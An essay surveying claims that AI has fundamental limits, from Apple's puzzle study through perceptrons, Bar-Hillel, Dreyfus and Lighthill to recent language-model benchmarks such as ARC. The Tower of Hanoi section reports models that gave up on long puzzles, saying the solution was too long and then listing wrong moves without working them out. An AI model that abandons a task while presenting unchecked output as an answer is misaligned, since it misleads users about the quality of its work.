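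*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered Apple's study. Someone who heard about the study secondhand could easily have concluded that Apple had proved AI cannot reason. Apple's paper contains no such proof, and its list of limitations describes the puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

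### Giving up and getting it wrong

The solution to Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles in length with each added disk, from 1,023 moves for ten disks to 32,767 for 15. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a 15-disk solution would take some 330,000 tokens, five times what Apple allowed. No model could have succeeded at that size, whatever its abilities. Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks.

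But the models failed long before they reached their output limit. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher, reran the Tower of Hanoi test and read what the models wrote. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the full solution was too long to write by hand, give a correct algorithm, and then list wrong moves without working them out. Lawsen quotes a similar remark from another test: "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This behavior would also explain why the chains of thought got shorter.

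Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from only a few trials. This suggests the models knew the method. But the program appears in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. Knowing a method is also different from being able to carry it out for a thousand steps.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models give up. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, all small enough to fit within the models' token limits, and separated wrong solutions from cases in which a model abandoned the task and stated that it exceeded its capacity. Giving up accounted for 73% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 11% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training a model on successful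 solutions that contained no such statements cut the behavior by more than half, so developers could remove much of it through training.

The critics were therefore right about most of the failures of the two main models Apple tested, but about a quarter of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures and a third of DeepSeek-R1's were plain mistakes. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found real mistakes when they had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Tower of Hanoi in short stages. At each stage, the model had to write only the next few moves from the current position, so the length of the full solution could not explain its failures. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

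In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes early, for example within about the first 100 moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They also turned off the randomness in how DeepSeek-R1 picks its tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed. Together, these results show that the failures weren't simply due to lack of space or unlucky token picks. The models may still have given up, because a model that lists moves without working them out will also go wrong early.

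One of Apple's observations fits that explanation well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. If it had worked through both puzzles with the same small chance of a mistake at each move, it should have got about equally far in each.

### How big was the boat?

Some versions of the River Crossing puzzle may have been impossible to solve. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot get across without breaking the rules. Lawsen objected that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve these versions.

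It isn't certain that Apple gave the models unsolvable puzzles. The paper's main text gives the boat's capacity as three for all the larger puzzles. But the prompt has a blank where the capacity goes, and the original appendix linked a capacity of three to puzzles with up to five pairs. When a reader pointed this out, Chan, who had made the same objection as Lawsen, agreed that the researchers might have used a boat for four, which makes the puzzle solvable for any number of pairs. In their reply, the researchers wrote that puzzles with six or more pairs need a boat for four and are less suitable for testing planning. They dropped those puzzles from the results but didn't state which boat the models had been given.

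The answer makes little difference to Apple's main finding, because the models were already failing with three pairs and a two-person boat, which is solvable. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. With a four-person boat, one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time. That takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but hardly any planning. With a three-person boat, very few sequences work, and the model has to search for one.

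Chan also noticed that, with three pairs, models seemed to do much better when the prompt used one of the puzzle's traditional names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands", than when it was about actors and agents. The names make no difference to the solution, so the models were probably relying partly on memory, which favors the sceptics.

### Marcus's defense

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus treats Apple's results as further support for an argument from 1998 that neural networks are unreliable outside their training data. A model that solves Tower of Hanoi with four disks may give the false impression that it has learned a general solution. Marcus concedes that many people also fail with eight disks, but argues that computers exist to do long, tedious tasks reliably, and that AGI should combine that reliability with human adaptability.

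That is a reasonable thing to want, but it changes the question. If AGI means a system that never makes a mistake in a thousand-step procedure, current language models fall short when they write out the steps themselves, and so do people. Chan admits to being unable to write out 1,023 moves without a mistake and says it is more sensible to write a program. A language model with a code interpreter can do the same. Marcus answers that models don't always write correct programs either, which is true, but this is an argument about how often they fail.

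Shojaee and colleagues defend excluding tools by comparing their test to a math exam, in which the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether students understand integration. That is fair for a scientist studying what networks compute. But they also ask how a model that cannot reliably follow steps on its own could be expected to write complex code. Quanta Magazine reports that AI agents, which surround a model with ordinary software that guides and checks its work, have transformed software engineering since the fall of 2025. Failure on long puzzles without tools turned out to be a poor predictor of whether models could write useful programs.

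Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told Marcus that the argument doesn't depend on humans being perfect. Mirzadeh's main evidence is that models did no better when the researchers gave them the algorithm, so that they only had to follow it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a stricter test. Models have to give the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The test labels the disks in a random order so that a memorized solution won't work, and it supplies a rule that identifies which disk to move at every step. Accuracy still collapses as the number of moves increases.

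So models do have trouble following a known procedure for a long time. But Chan's explanation is that they already knew the algorithm and just couldn't carry it out reliably, which accounts for the trouble without any general barrier to reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues tried to answer this by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again supplying the algorithm didn't help. However, that algorithm is a search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. Carrying it out by hand means working through many dead ends, so it is no surprise that having the algorithm didn't make the puzzle easier.

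### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's, at up to six levels of difficulty. The stronger models generally failed at higher levels. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable on River Crossing at levels where the other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often collapsed. GPT-5 Pro also lasted longest on Checker Jumping and solved about 80% of all the puzzles. Progress was uneven, though, since GPT-5 Pro collapsed at the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did not.

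Utsho and colleagues expected real reasoning to get worse gradually as puzzles got harder, so they took the abrupt collapses as a sign that models rely on brittle shortcuts. But LeCun's formula predicts a steep fall in Tower of Hanoi even if the error rate per move stays constant, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never corrects a mistake will solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten. A collapse on this puzzle therefore can't show whether a model was reasoning before it failed.

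By the same arithmetic, if the model got 99.99% of moves right, it would solve 90% of the ten-disk puzzles. A small improvement in accuracy per move can therefore remove a limit that looks absolute on a plot of the share of puzzles solved against the number of disks.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk in how developers trained now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whose earlier work Marcus cites alongside Apple's, agrees that newer models can follow steps for longer, though unevenly. But he thinks they mostly still don't learn the underlying algorithm, and instead piece together steps that resemble examples from their training. This claim is about how models succeed, so it could be right even if they go on to solve every puzzle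 anyone sets them. Kambhampati in effect allows this when he calls an OpenAI model's 2026 solution of a famous open problem in geometry part of "wondrous times".

How a model gets its answers still matters for some forecasts. Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that people want a system to get the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust it, including in fields where no program can check the result. A model that relies on resemblance to past examples may fail without warning on an unusual case. That is a good reason to expect uneven reliability, but not to conclude that AI will never do a particular task.

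### What a good argument for a limit would need

Chan doesn't rule out fundamental limits, but thinks that a convincing argument for one has to meet three demands.

1. It should rest on a mathematical proof that applies to real systems, or on a strong empirical trend, and not just on a few toy problems.
2. It should deal with what models already do well, such as writing code and holding a conversation. It has to explain why the limit hasn't prevented this and why it will matter later.
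3. It should give a reason to think that the limit will survive the efforts of researchers who are trying to remove it.

Apple's paper shows a trend from small puzzles to large ones, but evidence of a lasting limit would have to show a trend across generations of models. If one generation after another collapsed at eight disks, despite more computing power and new training methods, that would be a serious reason to suspect a barrier. Chan similarly says it would be worrying if models' reliability leveled off far below that of people. LeCun's argument could also become a good one if researchers found that the rate of unrepaired mistakes had stopped falling.

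The third demand is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows what researchers will try next. It is a suitable test for the word "cannot", which covers everything they might try. It would be too strict for an ordinary forecast, such as that next year's models will probably still make mistakes in very long puzzles. A record of how recent models have done is enough to support that.

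## Limit claims from 1960 to 2019 and what became of them

Researchers have had decades to get around some of the claimed limits. A few still hold, and several other claims were right about an obstacle but wrong that nobody would get past it.

### One layer of adjustable weights

In the late 1950s the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort images. In his Mark 1 machine, a grid of 400 sensors fed 512 "association units", which fed eight output units. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs, so people now call this design a single-layer perceptron. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of those weights sorted the examples correctly, training would find one after a finite number of corrections.

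For some tasks, no setting of the weights works. An output unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. With two inputs, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it switches on only when both inputs are on, which is the logical function AND. But no weights will make it compute exclusive-or (XOR), which requires it to switch on only when exactly one input is on.

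To see why, call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. When both inputs are off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* cannot be negative. Each input must be able to switch the unit on by itself, so *a* and *b* must both be greater than *t*. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on.

A single "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. The two inputs also connect directly to the output with weights of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5.

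| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total reaching the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

### The theorems in *Perceptrons* and the guess beside them

XOR is the parity problem for two bits. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied parity and similar problems for images of any size. They wanted a precise theory because they thought people used words such as "parallel" and "local" so loosely that the machines described this way belonged to "mythology rather than science".

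In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert assumed that each association unit takes input from only a small part of the image, since a unit connected to the whole image could compute the answer by itself. Under that assumption, they proved that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute parity, because at least one unit would need input from the entire image. They also proved that it cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, that task would require some units to take input from many hundreds of points each.

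One of their proofs about connected figures works much like the XOR argument. It uses a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for any unit to receive input from both. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure in two pieces. To classify these figures correctly, the perceptron needs each change alone to push the total above the threshold. Units that receive input from one end are unaffected by changes at the other, so when both ends change, the two increases add up and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

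These theorems are correct, but they apply only to single-layer perceptrons. Minsky and Papert offered little more than an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with more adjustable layers. They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover "some powerful convergence theorem" for such networks.

Specialists already knew that hidden units could compute XOR. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins explained, using XOR as its example, that networks with more layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody had a general rule for training the hidden layers. Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, provided one. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, which requires units that respond gradually instead of switching at a threshold. Unlike Rosenblatt's rule, it isn't guaranteed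 to find weights that solve a problem whenever such weights exist, but it works well enough that nearly all neural networks are now trained with it.

Minsky and Papert's remark about sterility was a bad guess, but they presented it as a guess and invited others to refute it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, nevertheless calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology.

### Whether researchers thought there was a proof

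In the popular story, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* halted neural network research for more than a decade. Minsky encouraged this version in 1981 when he told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons but "our book put a stop to those". The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argues in a 1996 article that people interpreted the book's proofs as showing that further progress was impossible and that the field had to abandon neural networks.

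Two of the three main American groups had already given up by about 1966, three years before *Perceptrons* came out, according to interviews in Olazaran (1991), *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers at once. Its training rule for single units was working very well in antennas, and later in telephone equipment, so Widrow switched to those applications. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute also failed to train more than one layer and was running out of money, so it hired one of Minsky's students and started building a robot with rule-based, symbolic AI.

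These researchers had earned their pessimism by working on the problem for years, rather than relying on somebody else's proof. Minsky may have influenced them, though. He had been attacking perceptrons at conferences since the late 1950s and had advised Rosen's institute. Rosen told Olazaran that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business".

Funding explains part of the decline. Rosenblatt's main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, gave grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, while the Defense Department's research agency ARPA could spend millions and preferred symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. Growth in American science funding also slowed from about 1965, and from 1970 Congress required Pentagon research to have direct military relevance. But the effects of funding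 and criticism are hard to separate, because Papert later acknowledged that the book was meant partly to stop funding from going to misleading uses of neural networks.

Hardware is a less convincing explanation. Marshall Yovits, also of the naval office, thought that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period" and that a large machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time. He may have been right about a large machine, but Widrow and Rosen had both been stopped by the lack of a training method, and nobody needed a large machine to discover how to train a network with a single hidden unit.

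The influence of *Perceptrons* is easier to see after 1969. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the "final structure". But Rosenblatt died in 1971, and few others could still respond. In 1976 two leaders of symbolic AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, cited the absence of specific competing theories as evidence for their own approach. Papert wrote in 1988 that the field had treated the book as "a proof that neural nets were universally bad".

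That is fairly good evidence that many people in AI believed in a proof that did not exist. But much of it comes from memories recorded after neural networks came back, when Papert had a reason to blame the book's readers and neural network researchers had a reason to blame the book. Papert's essay *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert website, compares the standard history to a fairy tale. Olazaran also starts from the theory that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, which makes it easy to underrate how badly the attempts to train deeper networks had gone.

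Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, though much of that decade's research belonged to neuroscience and psychology rather than AI. The book therefore didn't start the decline, but it probably prolonged it, because people came to think that a stalled line of research had been refuted. Someone in 1975 could have cited Minsky and Papert as having proved neural networks useless, but their book contains no such proof.

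### The box in the pen

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of only 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration led people to expect high-quality translation soon, as Hutchins explains in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was one of the first machine translation researchers and became the field's best-known critic.

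In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) asked how a machine would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a playpen. Readers choose the second meaning at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Neither a dictionary nor the surrounding sentences contain that information. Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose correctly, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

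Colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", because it would require a universal encyclopedia, and the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same in the right circumstances.

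The diagnosis was right, and so was the practical advice to stop waiting for full automation and build systems whose output human editors could correct. In 1966 a committee advising the American government also saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and funding fell sharply. The essay *Limitations of Computers as Translation Tools* later reported that most people in the field conceded that fully automatic high-quality translation was impossible.

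Bar-Hillel's mistake was to conclude that "no imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen" because nobody had a serious proposal for one. Developers later trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text, and the networks learned enough about boxes and pens to choose the playpen without anyone writing the universal encyclopedia by hand. The general idea of learning from data already existed when Bar-Hillel was writing, since his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, includes a section against the "Overestimation of Statistics".

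Whether a claim held up depended heavily on its wording. Bar-Hillel also wrote that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future", and that forecast held for decades. In a 1962 article he went further, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

### Dreyfus on chess and rules

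The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research more broadly in a 1965 paper, comparing it to alchemy. He argued that people recognize objects and understand ambiguous sentences through context and unconscious processes, which the programs of the time could not reproduce by following rules. He also described a pattern in which early success led to grand claims, followed by unexpected difficulties and disappointment.

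*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) judges that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons. The optimism of 1965 did fade, and ambiguity and context were among the problems that symbolic programs failed to solve. The paper also quotes the historian Daniel Crevier, who thought researchers might have acted on the criticisms much earlier if Dreyfus had been less aggressive.

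But Dreyfus also suggested that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers, and that building intelligent machines would eventually require "non-digital automata". He was right that good chess players don't work through every possibility, and that the chess programs of 1965 were poor. But two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat him, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had described how people play chess, but a machine didn't have to play the same way. Neural networks later handled much of the ambiguity and context he wrote about, and they also run on ordinary digital computers.

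Dreyfus later denied having claimed that any achievement was impossible. Armstrong and colleagues rely instead on the 1965 text, which they think strongly implies a limit.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His review was published with replies from specialists as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*. He called it a highly personal view, formed by a lay person in two months. He found respectable progress in automating specific tasks and in modeling the brain, though less than people had hoped. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect the two, mainly building general-purpose robots.

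Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A game program that considers 30 moves in each position must examine 900 sequences to look two moves ahead, 810,000 to look four ahead, and about 656 billion to look eight ahead. Faster computers help little, because a machine 30 times as fast can look only one move further in the same time. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he argued that general methods soon became too slow and that programs needed detailed knowledge of each problem.

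John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill named many authors but cited no specific papers. The council and much of the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI anyway and did not recover it for almost a decade.

Lighthill was largely right about the programs of the time. Searching blindly through possibilities still doesn't work for most interesting problems. But Lighthill also expected that within 25 years researchers would abandon the work that lay between engineering and brain science, and split the rest of AI between those two fields. They didn't, partly because they found ways for programs to learn the knowledge that guides a search instead of relying on people to supply it.

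### A hundred years for Go

The clearest example is the board game Go. After Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, The New York Times quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who thought it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat people at Go. There were good reasons to think so. A Go position offers around 250 possible moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining almost 4 billion sequences. A rule for judging who is ahead is also very hard to write, and the best programs at the time lost to fairly ordinary amateurs.

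AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. It had learned which moves were worth considering and which positions were good, first from human games and then from playing against itself. The number of possible move sequences was as large as ever, but the program could ignore nearly all of them.

Hut had said "may", which allows for an earlier date, so one early success doesn't refute the forecast outright. The mistake was to ignore the large chance that someone would find a different method within a hundred years. A forecaster who assumes that Go programs will keep searching as chess programs do, only on faster hardware, could easily estimate a century.

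### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer can match human mathematical understanding. *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a later book develop an argument that the philosopher John Lucas had published in 1961. It relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that for any formal system that includes basic arithmetic, one can write a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot be that system. He concluded that the mind cannot be a computer program, since the same argument applies to every such system.

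The mathematician can see only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the usual formal systems can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the system, the mathematician has to know that it is consistent, and nobody has any way to know that about a program as complicated as a human mind. People also contradict themselves, so a program that reasons as they do could be inconsistent.

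Armstrong and colleagues make a related point about Lucas. His argument assumes that a real program behaves like an ideal formal system that instantly derives everything it can prove, when it might behave more like a person. They also say that the argument sets no clear limit on what a machine could do in practice. The strongest testable prediction they can draw from it is that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and Gödel's theorem did not prevent this. Penrose could reply that the systems do so without understanding, but then the argument no longer helps forecast what AI can do.

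### Any work within twenty years

Optimists made mistakes just as large. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He had better grounds than most people, since he and Newell had written one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic and another that solved several kinds of puzzle. But in 1985 no machine could clean a hotel room or hold an ordinary conversation.

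In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would have average human intelligence and be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". Minsky denied having said it.

Armstrong and colleagues find similar overconfidence in the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organizers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Much of what people find easy, including things any child can do, is very hard to program. It seemed reasonable at the time to expect computers to manage such things soon, because they were already doing calculations that only highly trained people could do. Simon reasoned the same way when he generalized from logic and puzzles to all human work.

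### Telling better claims from worse ones

Dreyfus proved more reliable than the Dartmouth organizers, though it would have been reasonable to expect the opposite. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the organizers included some of the best-qualified people in the world, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing.

Experience doesn't seem to have helped people predict dates either. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of all the predictions, regardless of when they were made, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, as Simon had.

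Minsky and Papert's theorems, Dreyfus's account of rule-based programs and Lighthill's objection to blind search have held up well. Each was about a specific method and explained why it would fail. The errors came when people extended these claims to every deeper network, every digital computer or every imaginable program, usually only because nobody had yet thought of an alternative. The lack of a known alternative is a fair reason to expect slow progress for some years, but it is very weak evidence about what will happen over fifty.

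Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing a sweeping claim to its testable predictions. They apply this to a theorem implying that no form of intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. The theorem allows a program to outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet, even though it seems to rule out general AI.

Their verdicts also depend on when they were writing. In 2014 they could say that nobody had yet accomplished the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal, which included getting machines to use language. Language models now do that, and Dreyfus's doubts about digital computers look worse than they did then. Their five case studies, like the cases here, are famous, and people tend to remember limit claims that fail spectacularly. An engineer who correctly said in 1975 that a certain program would never scale up is unlikely to appear in any history,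 so these cases can't show what share of limit claims turn out to be wrong.

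## Limit claims about language models since 2020

The record of limit claims since 2020 also overrepresents famous failures, but it is much larger, and some of it includes dates and scores.

### What to count

*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched almost 250,000 research papers from January 2022 to March 2025 for discussion of LLM limitations. A language model rated each relevant abstract from 0 to 5, and its ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as people's agreed with each other. The search found 14,648 papers that discuss limitations in at least moderate detail, including 559 that are entirely about limitations. Another 24,721 mention a limitation only briefly, for example to justify a new method. By early 2025, papers in the first group made up over 30% of research on LLMs.

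Perhaps very few of these papers make limit claims. A paper that reports a weakness and offers a remedy implies that the weakness can be removed. Kostikova and colleagues sorted papers by topic, such as reasoning or hallucination, but did not separate "models do this badly" from "models cannot do this" or check which weaknesses later disappeared.

Scoring a claim requires its date, a test that both sides would have accepted, and some idea of which systems it covers. The claim "Language models don't really understand" has none of these, so it can never be shown to be wrong.

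The table below lists eight well-known claims. Seven come from researchers: the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the AI researcher Hector Levesque, LeCun, Kambhampati, and François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests. The eighth comes from Vitor, a reader of Scott Alexander's blog.

| Claim | About today's models or structure? | Outcome | What made the difference |
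|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020: a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning | Structure | No agreed test | – |
| Bender and Koller, 2020: no pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | Structure | Wrong by the time they presented it; GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit sums | Scale |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020: GPT-3 lacks common sense, and more data won't make it trustworthy | Both | Most published examples solved by 2022; trustworthiness still in dispute | Scale and new training |
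| Levesque and colleagues, 2012: answering Winograd schemas takes real thought | What a test measures | About 90% correct by 2020 | Scale, sometimes with extra training |
| LeCun, January 2022: no model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table under it | Structure | Wrong within about a year | Scale and new training |
| Vitor, June 2022: image generators can't combine objects as told without a world model | Structure | Alexander won the bet in 2025 | New design and training |
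| Kambhampati, 2022 to 2024: LLMs cannot plan by themselves | Structure | From about 35% to 97.8% on simple problems by September 2024 | Chain of thought and reinforcement learning |
| Chollet, 2024: larger LLMs alone will not solve ARC | Structure | 87.5% on the first test in December 2024, and later versions followed | Chain of thought, reinforcement learning and adaptation during the test |

### The octopus and the moving table

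Bender and Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually takes one person's place. It passes for that person in small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest, because it has never seen a bear or a stick and knows only patterns of symbols.

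Bender and Koller's general claim was that form alone does not contain enough information to recover meaning. Borchmann (2025) replies in *Language Models Model Language* that most words get their meaning from their relations to other words. On this view, a model needs to have learned how "justice" relates to "law", "crime" and thousands of other words to use it correctly, and whether this amounts to human-like understanding is irrelevant. Bender and Koller could accept that a model uses the word correctly and still deny that it knows what justice is. No test score would settle this disagreement, so their claim is of very little use to a forecaster.

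"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) does make a prediction about arithmetic. It reports that GPT-2 produced nonsense when given the words "Three plus five equals", and argues that the problem is beyond any pure language model. GPT-3 came out in May 2020, a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented the paper. It was trained only to predict text, yet with some examples in the prompt it got every two-digit addition in its developers' test right. GPT-2 had probably seen too few worked sums. Text on the internet contains a great many, and a larger model could learn from them.

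Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 in August 2020. In one of their stories, a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The tests were useful evidence about GPT-3, which passed about as many as it failed. By 2022, newer versions handled most of the published failures, though some of that improvement may have come from OpenAI training them on those examples. Marcus and Davis also argued that more data would make such models more fluent but not trustworthy, and that claim has held up much better than the examples.

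Levesque and colleagues proposed Winograd schemas as a better version of the Turing test. In a typical schema, a machine reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer but not the grammar, so grammar doesn't help. By 2020 language models got about nine in ten of the original questions right. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Davis, Marcus and three colleagues conceded that AI had beaten the test, but concluded that passing it didn't require common sense. They may be right, since models used statistical shortcuts in some of the questions, but then the original claim that passing would require common sense was wrong.

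In 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because this is too obvious to write down. He concluded that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on text, answered such questions correctly by the end of that year. People rarely write that objects move with tables, but they do write about spilled coffee, tablecloths and luggage on trolleys, and a model can combine what it learns from such descriptions. LeCun may still be right that text contains only a small part of what people know about the physical world, but his example illustrated this poorly.

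### Foxes, blocks and puzzle grids

In June 2022 the best image generators could draw a fox or an astronaut, but often failed at "an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick", for example by putting the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this failure showed that the programs lacked an internal model of the world, and that fixing it would amount to solving AI in general. Alexander bet that by June 2025 a program would get at least three of five such prompts right, with ten attempts at each.

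Three months later Alexander announced that he had won, using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers thought he had judged the pictures too generously, and he withdrew the claim. He did win in 2025, with the image generator that OpenAI had built into GPT-4o. Alexander had argued that larger models would solve such problems, but GPT-4o differed from earlier image generators in more than size. It produced pictures piece by piece within the language model, whereas OpenAI's earlier generators, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, used a separate method called diffusion. Alexander's forecast was therefore correct, but the result doesn't show that larger size was the reason.

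Kambhampati's group tested planning by asking language models to rearrange blocks. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the problems. When the researchers disguised the problems by replacing words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, it solved almost none, although the change makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. Kambhampati concluded that LLMs retrieve plans that look right instead of working out a plan. He also argued that a model that uses the same amount of computation on every token can't be searching for a plan.

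In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. Kambhampati's group soon reported that the model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of longer ones. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 could compete with a good conventional planner on standard problems, and that its performance fell less than that of earlier models when the problems were disguised.

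In Chollet's ARC puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a new rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. In 2024 Chollet argued that larger language models would not solve the puzzles, because they mostly apply patterns they have already seen. GPT-4o solved about 5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with much more computing power.

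Chollet's organization then released harder tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of this year's contest on the second test scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for last year's winner. The third test, released in March 2026, consists of small games without stated rules or goals, so players have to learn what to do by trial and error. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra completed 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who tried them. The model turned what it saw into logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

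### When a system stops being a "pure" language model

Sceptics often reply that the systems that succeeded are no longer pure language models. This is often accurate, because developers have added reinforcement learning, chains of thought and tools. One can test whether the reply defends the original claim by checking whether the reasons given for that claim still apply to the new system.

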